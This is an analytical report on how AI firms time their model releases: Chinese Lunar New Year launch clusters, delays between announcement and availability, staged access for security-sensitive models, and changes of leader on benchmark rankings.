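Alibaba's launch of Qwen2.5-Max on Lunar New Year's Day attracted the most comment. Reuters' *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3* (2025) calls the timing unusual, since most people were off work with their families, and takes it as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek. To Vima's *Alibaba releases its own AI model claiming it rivals DeepSeek V3* mentions another theory, that Alibaba wanted the public's attention on a day off. Alibaba's announcement claimed that the model beat DeepSeek-V3 almost across the board. This shows that Alibaba saw DeepSeek as a rival, but it doesn't show when Alibaba chose the date.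 The Qwen team had released another model that Monday, as Fortune (2025) reported, so the holiday launch may have been the last of a planned series.

The clearest statement about timing came from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said after DeepSeek released R1 that his company would bring some releases forward, according to 联合早报's *全球大模型进入“月更”期 中美AI企业卷入“无限游戏”* (roughly, "Large models enter a monthly cycle as US and Chinese AI firms are drawn into an 'infinite game'").

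### The 2026 season

*China's Moonshot releases a new open-source model Kimi K2.5* reports that in January 2026 the technology news site The Information expected a new DeepSeek model in February. The official Lunar New Year holiday began on 15 February, according to Harici's *Chinese tech rivals ready second wave of AI models* (2026). A firm trying to launch before DeepSeek would therefore have aimed for much the same weeks as one trying to finish before the holiday.

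Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3-Max on 26 January, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 the next day. Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot unveils new AI model ahead of DeepSeek release* describes these and other upgrades as a rush to launch before DeepSeek.

The busiest week began on 9 February. The Standard's *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock*, a Reuters story, lists four launches on Wednesday, by Zhipu, MiniMax, iFlytek and NetEase Youdao. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a video generator, on Thursday and an image generator on Friday. An upgrade to ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, was still due. Alibaba followed with Qwen 3.5 on Monday 16 February, Lunar New Year's Eve.

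Many of these products were not frontier models. Tencent released a compressed model for devices such as phones, and NetEase Youdao released a desktop assistant. 新智元 counts new flagship models from four firms in the week before the holiday. DeepSeek only increased the amount of text its chatbot could handle at once, from 128,000 tokens to 1 million, and did not release V4 until April.

According to The Standard, the firms hoped to draw attention away from DeepSeek, or at least to avoid being caught off guard again. Neither this story nor Bloomberg's cites anyone at the firms as a source for this motive. The journalists follow the industry and their interpretation is plausible, but they may have inferred it partly from the release dates.

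The firms also had investors to impress, and a strong new model would have helped with that regardless of what DeepSeek was doing. Zhipu and MiniMax had listed in Hong Kong in January, and Zhipu filed for a second listing in Shanghai two days after launching GLM-5. Moonshot had raised $500 million in December at a valuation of $4.3 billion, and was seeking more at up to $5 billion when it released K2.5.

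### Why firms launch before the holiday

Chinese technology companies treat the start of the Lunar New Year holiday as a deadline for launching products, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026). Staff go home for the holiday, so a team that misses the deadline may have to wait until they return or launch with few engineers available to fix problems. Much of the country is also at home looking at social media, which makes a launch just before the holiday good publicity.

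A firm concerned about staffing would launch several working days before Lunar New Year, as Zhipu and MiniMax did, while one concerned about its audience could launch during the holiday, as Alibaba did in both years.

The largest companies also run holiday promotions to attract new users, which gives them another reason to put their best models in their apps before those users arrive. Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan (about $400 million) on coupons to get people to shop through its Qwen app, which brought in more than 120 million orders in six days. Tencent and Baidu ran large holiday giveaways too, according to Asia Society's *China 5*.

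Lunar New Year would probably produce a cluster of launches even if DeepSeek did not exist. That cluster would still reflect rivalry, because the companies giving away money are competing for the same users. As with films that open on a holiday weekend, the date attracts all the firms, which may then adjust their launches within that period in response to each other.

### April 2026

The launches of 20 to 24 April provide a comparison outside the Lunar New Year holiday. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) reports that Moonshot and Alibaba both released models on the Monday and that DeepSeek released its long-awaited V4 on the Friday. 新智元 counts flagship releases from four Chinese firms in those five days. One would expect this pattern if rivals had heard that V4 was coming and wanted to launch before it.

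Moonshot's own schedule explains the date of Kimi K2.6 about as well as a reaction to DeepSeek does. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.5 came 82 days after the previous main release, Kimi K2 Thinking, and K2.6 came 83 days after K2.5, so Moonshot would plausibly have launched in the second half of April anyway. Moonshot also does not always launch close to DeepSeek. When DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025, Moonshot's nearest release in the table was 25 days earlier.

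American firms also launched in this period, Anthropic on 16 April and OpenAI on 23 April. The dates alone are equally consistent with DeepSeek responding to OpenAI.

A rough calculation gives the odds of a cluster like April's arising by chance. 新智元 counted at least 28 Chinese flagships by 22 September, or about 0.74 a week over 38 weeks. If they had come out at random at that steady rate, any given week would have had a 0.7 percent chance of containing four or more. The chance of at least one such week in the 38 is about 23 percent, and of two or more about 3 percent.

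The February and April clusters together are therefore hard to attribute to chance. But if the holiday explains the February cluster, one more crowded week is not very surprising. These figures are approximate because 28 is a minimum and the release rate probably changed during the year.

Other busy periods also fell outside the holiday. IT168's *大模型按月发布之后，“选哪个模型”成了开发者的常驻成本* (2026), an article about the burden on developers of choosing between models, counts ten flagship models released by Chinese and US firms in July 2026. It attributes this to several firms moving to monthly releases, which makes their launches overlap more often.

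### Separating the holiday from DeepSeek

Lunar New Year falls on a different date each year, so launches timed to the holiday should move with it. The holiday was 19 days later in 2026 than in 2025. Alibaba's holiday launch was 18 days later, while Moonshot's January launch was 7 days later. Alibaba's launches seem to follow the holiday closely, so its 2025 date now looks less like an emergency response to DeepSeek than it did at the time.

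This comparison cannot rule out that the 2026 holiday rush was partly a delayed reaction to DeepSeek, whose success around the 2025 holiday may have taught its rivals to launch then. Launches from before 2025 would help, because rivals had less reason to watch DeepSeek at that time. Zhipu released GLM-4 on 16 January 2024, 25 days before Lunar New Year, but a single launch is weak evidence for or against a rush. A researcher would need a full list of launches for at least 2023 and 2024.

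Another test uses the delay of DeepSeek's launch, which was expected in February but slipped to April. Firms that mainly want to launch first can wait too and use the time to improve or test their models, while firms that mainly want to finish before the holiday will keep their dates. The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year* reported in advance that Zhipu and MiniMax planned to launch before the holiday, and both did, though DeepSeek had not yet launched.

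This slightly favours the holiday explanation. But journalists still expected V4 "soon" in mid-February, so the firms may not have known about the delay when they launched. A proper test would need each firm's internal launch date from before and after it learned that V4 would be late.

If a firm moved a launch forward for the holiday, the interval before the launch should also be short and the one after it long. GLM-5 came 51 days after GLM-4.7, and GLM-5.1 came 55 days after GLM-5. These intervals are nearly equal, so if Zhipu moved GLM-5 forward for the holiday or for DeepSeek, it probably did so by days rather than months.

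### Open weights and the value of being first

DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Access through DeepSeek's own servers cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, about one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's prices for o1.

Some rivals responded by changing how they released models. Within days of DeepSeek's app overtaking ChatGPT in US downloads from Apple's App Store, Baidu and other leading firms began to open parts of their models, according to Gulf Times. This is better evidence of a reaction to DeepSeek than most of the launch dates, because Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had publicly argued that closed systems would dominate.

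Open weights could make it more valuable to launch first. Other companies can host an open model without paying its developer, so much of the developer's benefit comes from adoption. Caixin Global's *Moonshot AI Gets More Into Agents With New Model* (2026) reports that several companies, including Perplexity and Genspark, had built on Moonshot's K2. Once a company has adapted its software to one free model, it has little reason to switch to an equally good one released a month later.

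But a firm that publishes first also helps its rivals catch up, because they can study its weights and methods. DeepSeek explicitly allowed others to train models on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation. Cong Lin, an economist at Nanyang Business School, told Lianhe Zaobao that rivals can copy the abilities of closed models through distillation too, so no lead lasts long. A firm might therefore do better to let someone else go first. It isn't clear whether helping rivals outweighs the advantage of publishing first, and the answer may depend on whether the firm earns its money from the model or from another business, such as Alibaba's cloud division.

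Rushing a release is also riskier with open weights. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix it or withdraw access, but it can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. Cutting a week of safety testing could therefore do more harm before an open release than before a closed release of a similarly capable model.

### The debate over "release inflation"

By late 2026, Chinese commentators were asking whether frequent releases still meant much. TMTPost's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* (24 November 2026) calls this "release inflation". The Chinese title contrasts handing in an exam paper with merely going through the motions. The article argues that launching models has become a goal in itself, and that users notice less and less difference between successive models.

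The article's main examples are American. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and the article suggests that OpenAI hurried because it needed to show investors that its costs were falling. It infers this motive from the dates and OpenAI's losses. The article also reports that OpenAI had halted the previous version in October over safety and alignment problems and spent a month reworking it, which suggests that the company was willing to delay a release for some problems.

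Analysts cited in Soha's *AI Trung Quốc rơi vào “Khủng hoảng thừa”*, a Vietnamese article on China's "surplus crisis" in AI, say "model fatigue" is more pronounced in China than in the United States, and that users increasingly respond only to large improvements or large price cuts. 联合早报 reports that Zhipu told customers GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its gains came from post-training. The investor Guo Tao told the newspaper that firms would continue to release new versions frequently but would rarely make major advances in the underlying models.

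If this is right, short intervals between releases are a poor measure of how fast research is moving, though they could still reflect rivalry. Ding Xinyan, the founder of a start-up accelerator in Singapore, argued in the same article that firms have to keep updating their models because users can easily switch.

Epoch AI's capability scores offer a partial check on whether releases now contain less. These are Zhipu's main releases up to June 2026.

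| Model | Release date | Days since previous | ECI score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 30 September 2025 | – | 140.96 | – |
| GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | 83 | 143.84 | +2.88 |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 51 | 146.50 | +2.66 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 55 | 150.67 | +4.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 70 | 152.72 | +2.05 |

Each release scored at least 2 points higher than the last, so Zhipu was not simply renaming the same product. The uncertainty in each score is larger than any single gain, but the total rise of nearly 12 points is too large to dismiss as noise. The dates also contradict 联合早报's claim that Zhipu's release intervals kept getting shorter in 2026. The intervals were 51, 55 and 70 days, followed by 59 days to GLM-5.3 on 14 August.

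Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 3 points higher than K2.5, but K2.7 Code, released 53 days later, scored 1.3 points lower than K2.6. K2.7 Code was a programming model, so a general index may undervalue it. Counting it as a flagship would make Moonshot's releases appear to speed up between April and June, even though the company's best overall score did not change.

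## Delays between announcing a model and making it available

Since a firm can announce a model before it is ready, a long wait between announcement and availability may be a sign of rivalry, as vaporware was in the software industry. But a firm may also announce a working model and hold it back because it is short of chips or worried about misuse.

### Measuring the delay

The delay is the number of days from the first public announcement of a model to its general availability. Under the codebook above, the count starts when the firm names the model and describes what it can do, so a teaser does not start it. PrimeTel's *Google introduces Gemini, its largest and most capable AI model* (2023) mentions that Google had teased Gemini at its conference in May 2023. Counting from that teaser would make the delay for Gemini Ultra, the largest version, about nine months instead of 64 days.

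The delay runs from a model's announcement until anyone can use it, whether through an open preview or a paid subscription. A model with a waiting list doesn't yet count as available. The official version of DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 13 August 2026, 111 days after the preview of 24 April, but Epoch AI lists the weights as open without restriction from April, so the delay was zero.

Partial rollouts need a note beside the date. OpenAI, for example, initially left out the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area when it released its video generator, Sora. A feature that arrives after its model gets its own row, as with the voice mode that OpenAI demonstrated at GPT-4o's launch but released later.

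| Product | Announced | Generally available | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro (in Google's chatbot) | 6 December 2023 | 6 December 2023 | 0 |
| Gemini Ultra | 6 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 | 64 |
| Sora | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 |
| GPT-4o's voice mode | 13 May 2024 | 24 September 2024 | 134 |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
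| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 |

(The date for GPT-4o's voice mode is when OpenAI began opening it to all subscribers on its main paid plan.)

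AI firms usually release a model the day they announce it, and Epoch AI gives a single date for most of the main models since 2025. The four delays of two months or more all began between December 2023 and December 2024. People remember these cases partly because the waits were long, so the table can't show how common such delays were.

An average of completed delays also leaves out models that never arrived, such as Gemini 3.5 Pro, which fits the definition of vaporware better than any model in the table. It missed its June 2026 launch, and Google was still testing it with partners in July, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). In September, Google said it no longer planned to release the model, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

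### Gemini Ultra

In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced three sizes of model on 6 December 2023. Google put the middle one, Gemini Pro, into its Bard chatbot that day. Selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts would try the largest, Gemini Ultra, before the wider access that Google promised for "early next year".

Google was clearly responding to OpenAI. In the announcement, Google included charts comparing Ultra with GPT-4 and claimed that Ultra beat the best existing results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. SiliconANGLE (2023) described Google as scrambling to catch up with ChatGPT, released a year earlier. But GPT-4 had been available for nearly nine months, so Google was responding to OpenAI's position rather than to a launch that week. A search for rivals' launches in the preceding days would miss this kind of response.

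SiliconANGLE also mentions reports that the unveiling would be delayed until January, and suggests that the phased release might explain those reports. Google may have kept its announcement date and delayed only the product.

The product mostly matched the announcement. Google put Ultra on sale on 8 February for $19.99 a month in more than 150 countries (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*). It had trained the model further since the announcement, so customers did not get exactly the version that had produced the December scores. In the February post, Google also promised "expanded multimodal capabilities" (handling images, sound and video as well as text) at a later date, although in December it had presented these as one of Gemini's main strengths.

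Few consumers had much reason to wait for Ultra. The Decoder noted in December that nobody knew whether Google would charge for it. ChatGPT subscribers also pay by the month and can switch when something better arrives. In the earlier example, the old program was worth 6 units a month and the new one 10. Suppose the new one arrives after two months. A customer who must commit to one program for the year should wait, because ten months of the new program are worth 10 × 10 = 100 units and twelve months of the old one only 12 × 6 = 72. A customer who can switch should buy the old program now and change later, which is worth 2 × 6 + 10 × 10 = 112. An early announcement is therefore more likely to delay purchases by companies about to build software around one supplier's model than purchases by monthly subscribers.

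### Sora and o3

OpenAI's *Sora*, published on 15 February 2024, introduced a model that could generate videos up to a minute long but gave no release date. Safety testers and some artists and filmmakers got access. OpenAI said it was sharing its research early to get feedback and show the public what was coming.

The timing of OpenAI's Sora announcement is consistent with a response to Google, which announced Gemini 1.5 Pro the same day. OpenAI needed only finished clips and a web page, so it could have published them on any day. According to DW's *ChatGPT makers unveil Sora, AI for making short videos* (2024), Altman also sought attention for the model by inviting users of X to suggest prompts and quickly posting the results. But none of this shows that OpenAI knew when Google would make its announcement.

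A month later, OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, told the Wall Street Journal that Sora would be released "later this year", as Futurism reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is slow enough to grab a snack* cites Bloomberg as reporting that OpenAI had no schedule because it didn't want to take safety risks in a year with many elections and because the model was not technically ready.

The released product differed from the one in the February clips. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) introduced Sora Turbo, a much faster version that was limited to 20 seconds of video instead of a minute. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its Sora video generator generally available* (2024), 20-second videos required a plan that cost ten times as much as the standard one, whose subscribers got five seconds. OpenAI also wrote that it was still working to make the technology affordable for everyone.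 It had evidently announced Sora long before it had a product it could sell widely. One would expect this from a firm trying to impress rivals' customers, but also from a laboratory publishing a research result.

Film studios are the customers most likely to have waited. Barmack (2024), in *Fear and Unease*, writes that the preview "shook and divided Hollywood". A studio might have put off buying effects software, but it had little basis for planning without a release date or a price. Finding out whether any studios delayed purchases would require their purchasing records or sales figures for competing video tools.

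OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, on the last of twelve days of promised announcements, so it would have had a reason to present something impressive that day even if Google had not launched Gemini 2.0 nine days earlier. OpenAI released a smaller version, o3-mini, on 31 January and o3 itself on 16 April. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out between o3's announcement and its release. Customers choosing a model in early 2025 could have taken o3 into account even though they couldn't yet use it.

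### Chip shortages and unfinished safety work

A firm can have a working model but too few chips to serve everyone. In March 2023, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4 that could handle much longer texts, but few users had it by June. According to an account in Fortune (2023), Altman blamed a chip shortage in a meeting with developers. He later wrote that a lack of computing power was forcing OpenAI and its competitors to limit their products and delay features, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build own AI infrastructure*. He was arguing for more public investment in computing, so he had an interest in stressing the shortage.

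If a chip shortage delays a product, the firm will probably keep rationing it after launch. After launching Sora, OpenAI limited subscribers on the standard plan to 50 videos a month. But rationing doesn't prove that a chip shortage caused the whole delay, since other problems may have contributed.

Safety work was also unfinished in both cases above. Google still had outside testers looking for ways to make Ultra misbehave, and OpenAI was building a tool to detect videos made by Sora. This work explains why customers had to wait after the announcement, but not why the firms announced when they did, since either could have finished the work first. The need for outside testers only partly explains an early announcement, because firms can recruit testers privately.

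### Staged access in 2026

By 2026, some models had become good enough at finding flaws in software that general release could help attackers. As part of its safety plan, a firm can delay general release and give defenders the model first, so that they can fix flaws before anyone else can use it to find them.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations. According to the website Fixed Intel, the partners in Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, included Microsoft and Cisco, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to ordinary customers on 9 June. The public therefore waited about two months if the two models count as one product. If they count separately, Mythos Preview never became generally available and Fable 5 had no delay. Mythos Preview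 was not vaporware in either case, because outside organisations could use it on their own software.

OpenAI also opened GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, on 3 September, but promised wider access within days.

Google's restricted start for Gemini 4 Argon is harder to classify. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". Vetted cybersecurity teams got it first, and Google planned to use their feedback to strengthen its safeguards, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires background checks on organisations that apply and forbids them from sharing access. These controls suggest that Google wanted more than publicity.

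But Google also gave customers a reason to wait. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google had already set an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of what Anthropic was then charging for its flagship. A company about to sign a contract with Anthropic could have waited for the lower price. The News International describes Argon's wider release as an attempt to regain ground lost to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google may have wanted both to protect against misuse and to keep customers from committing to a rival.

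Google opened Argon to customers on 13 October, announcing it in a second post by Kavukcuoglu. Free users still had no access, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* in Digital Trends. The same day, Google published a separate account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

Argon and GPT-5.6 both reached the public 13 days after they were announced. A common review procedure might explain the match, since the government scheme allows up to 30 days, but two delays could easily be the same by coincidence.

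### How rivalry can lengthen or shorten the delay

Let A be the announcement date, R the date when the model is ready for release, and G the date of general availability. Then

G − A = (R − A) + (G − R).

The delay between announcing a model and making it available has two parts. The first is the time from the announcement until the model is ready, and the second is the time the firm then holds the model before release. Rivalry can lengthen the first part and shorten the second, so responses of the same size can change the total delay in opposite directions. Suppose firm X announces its model 50 days before it is ready and then holds it for 10 days, while firm Y announces its model when it is ready and holds it for 60. Both delays are 60 days. If a rival's launch leads X to announce 20 days earlier and Y to hold its model for 20 fewer days, X's delay rises to 80 days and Y's falls to 40.

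Sora was probably like X's model, while Mythos Preview and Argon look more like Y's. A long delay in 2026 may therefore indicate caution, and it would be more worrying if a firm shortened a planned period of restricted access after a rival launched.

Outsiders usually can't observe R, so they have to judge from what the firm says and does. In the table, "signalling" means announcing early to influence customers or rivals, and "gating" means deliberately restricting a working model.

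| Observation | Favours | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A rival launches within days of the announcement | Signalling | This often happens by chance when releases are frequent |
| Nobody outside the firm has access | Signalling | The firm may consider the model too dangerous to share |
| The release date is vague or missing | Signalling | A firm waiting for test results may not know the date |
| The firm names its early users | Gating | Well-known partners are also good publicity |
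| The firm publishes safety reasons | Gating | A firm with an unfinished model can give the same reasons |

Named early users are probably the best evidence of gating, because they can tell others whether the model works. Safety reasons alone are weaker evidence, because Google and OpenAI gave them for Ultra and Sora as well as for the 2026 models.

A rival's launch in the days before an announcement is weaker evidence of a response than it used to be, because launches are now more frequent. On Segreto's list, a flagship appeared every 29 days on average in 2024 and every 8 days in 2026. If launches came at random at those rates, the chance of at least one in the week before any given announcement would be 1 − e^(−7/29), or about 21 percent, in 2024 and about 58 percent in 2026. Both figures are slightly too high because they include the announcing firm's own launches. The timing of Argon's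 announcement, eight days after Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models, is therefore very weak evidence that Google was responding to them.

Some signalling also happens too early for this measure to capture. Google first mentioned Gemini 4 in July 2026, while Gemini 3.5 Pro was overdue, and described the work as its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". Around the same time, an analyst asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, how confident he was that Gemini models could stay at the frontier. Nobody outside Google could use Gemini 4 yet, and Google had not described what it could do.

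## Changes of leader on public rankings and the lag behind the leader

Investors and journalists often use public rankings of models to judge whether a firm is at the frontier. A firm can launch models as often as it likes, but it takes first place only when one of them outscores every other firm's. Changes of leader might therefore be a better sign of competition than launches.

### How a ranking produces a leader

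To calculate the ECI, Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark, which has this general form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent, so a score of 50 percent indicates higher capability on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. Epoch AI estimates all these values together and requires at least four benchmark results for each model. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The model with the highest estimated capability leads. Google DeepMind, whose models are in the ranking, funded and took part in the research behind the index, according to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*.

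LMArena, a public website, ranks models by preference instead. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A model with a 20-point lead wins about 53 percent of votes against the runner-up, so it can rank first without most visitors noticing much difference.

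### How long leaders last

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (8 July 2026). OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, the leader has changed 17 times and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*.

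The article suggests two explanations for this: GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals took unusually long to match, and competition has also become much fiercer since. If GPT-4 was an outlier, a comparison that starts with it makes every later lead look short.

Leads can also be short without any rivalry. In the earlier example of four firms that each release a model every 120 days, the lead would change every 30 days if each model were slightly better than the last, even if the firms ignored one another. Faster progress also shortens leads. The best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A model that is 4 points ahead keeps its lead for six months if its rivals gain 8 points a year, but for only about three months if they gain 15. Rivalry may be one reason progress sped up, but the length of leads can't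 show whether it is.

### Counting companies instead of models

In only ten of the 17 changes did the lead pass from one company to another, according to Epoch AI's list of record-setting models up to June 2026. In most of the other cases, OpenAI replaced its own model. The table below shows the leaders from GPT-5 onwards. Where a firm released several versions on the same day, the table gives the one with the highest score.

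| Leader | Company | Released | ECI score | Uncertainty interval | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 147.4–157.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 150.9–160.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 152.2–161.4 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | 155.6 | 152.3–163.1 | 0 |
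| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 153.8–164.1 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 155.4–165.5 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 | Still leading in mid-June |

Anthropic held first place for less than an hour. Leaving that out reduces the number of changes of company from ten to eight. OpenAI then led continuously for more than six months, from 11 December to at least mid-June, although its leading model changed three times. Since March 2024, the 17 changes average one about every seven weeks, the ten changes of company one every twelve weeks, and the eight one every fifteen weeks.

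The count can also go up if a researcher excludes the Pro versions, as one might reasonably do because they are expensive and few customers use them. Claude Opus 4.7 would then have taken the lead from GPT-5.4 by 0.09 points in April and lost it to GPT-5.5 a week later, and Claude Fable 5 would have won it back in June. There would be seven changes of company from GPT-5 onwards instead of four.

OpenAI may have replaced its own models because it was worried about Google or Anthropic, but any evidence of that comes from the launch dates, not the ranking.

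Keenable reported that gaps between records rose from 15.8 days at the end of 2025 to 28.2 by July 2026. Those figures come from an index on a website called temperature2.com, not from Epoch AI or the release tracker that supplied Keenable's other numbers. In the table above, gaps shortened at around the same time, from an average of 42 days for the three between August and December 2025 to 33 days for the four from then until April 2026. Both series contain too few gaps for either change to mean much.

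### How certain the leader is

Each leader's uncertainty interval in the table overlaps the next leader's. Even GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven months apart, have overlapping intervals. GPT-5.5 Pro is the first model in the table whose whole interval lies above GPT-5's.

Revisions to the data can change who led. Epoch AI published one edition of its scores with an analysis of Chinese models and another with an analysis of open-weight models. Across these two editions and the one used for the GPT-4 finding, the results of three close contests differed.

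| Contest | Edition on Chinese models | Edition on open-weight models | Edition on GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and Grok 4 | 146.76 and 147.42 | 147.27 and 147.43 | 147.10 and 147.10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 153.99 and 152.03 | 153.45 and 153.72 | 153.43 and 153.75 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 155.89 and 156.63 | 155.85 and 155.07 |

In the edition with the open-weight analysis, xAI would have led for about four weeks in the summer of 2025 and Google for two weeks in early 2026. That adds four changes of leading company, since the lead went back to OpenAI both times. In the edition with the Chinese analysis, GPT-5.2 never took the lead from Google.

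Two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. Models are tested on many of the same benchmarks, so an error in estimating a benchmark's difficulty moves their scores in the same direction. Suppose each score has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, a model that scores 3.4 points higher than another has about a 79 percent chance of being better. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the chance is about 96 percent. But for a lead of 0.3 points, like the one GPT-5.3-Codex had over Opus 4.6, the chance is only 53 percent with independent errors and 56 percent with correlated ones.

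Epoch AI revised the index on 4 November 2026 to use a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different scores are given the data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists two gains, better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly. These help in studying changes of leader, where the useful quantity is the probability that the new leader is better than the old one. A researcher could add up these probabilities instead of counting every 0.1-point lead as a full change.

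Rankings also disagree. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but was three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index. The leader can also depend on whether models are dated by announcement or by general availability. Mowshowitz's *AI #192* notes that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon as the new leader on Artificial Analysis while the public still couldn't use it. Fable 5.2 reached the public one day before Carbon did. If Fable 5.2 scored higher, Google led for twelve days by announcement date but never led by general availability date.

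Firms can also influence their rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on LMArena before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and the random error in each rating had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated version would look about 20 points better than it is, on average. LMArena replied that it publishes ratings only for models that firms release publicly. New votes after the release would remove the part of the rating that was due to luck. But if voters prefer some versions to others, a firm that tests 27 still has an advantage over one that tests two.

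The ECI is less exposed to this because Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent rankings. Developers can still tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than they appear from their scores.

### How far behind the followers are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI, compared with about three months in an analysis it published in 2025. The average difference in score was 8 points. Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a lag ranging from four to 14 months. The two averages cover different periods, so they don't show that open-weight models are closer to the lead than Chinese ones.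 Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

If a smaller gap meant a more intense race, the change from three months to four would suggest that the race had eased slightly while release intervals were still falling. The change is small and could come from a handful of models.

Epoch AI's scores also allow a comparison of individual firms. The table lists the first rival model that scored at least as high as each of several models from the spring of 2026.

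| Model | Released | Score | First rival to score as high | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 158.3 | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 47 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December | 118 |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 7 April | 150.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | 140 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | 153 |
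| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 19 May | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | 182 |

Anthropic was five to seven weeks behind OpenAI, while the Chinese firms were about five to six months behind the leading American model. With a lead of five weeks, OpenAI cannot delay a launch for long without being overtaken, so the pressure is probably strongest between these two firms.

The length of a gap depends on how one measures it. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 came out 140 days after a leading model first reached its score. It was also the first Chinese model in the table of scores to pass GPT-5, 243 days after GPT-5's release. The second gap is longer because GLM-5.1 scored slightly higher than even GPT-5 Pro, so the first leading model to reach its score was more recent than GPT-5.

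### Why a small gap is ambiguous

A small gap may mean that the follower is working as fast as it can to overtake, or that copying is easy. If a follower can reproduce in four months whatever the leader publishes, it will stay four months behind whether or not the leader hurries. The follower may need much less effort than the leader did, as with distillation from DeepSeek's models.

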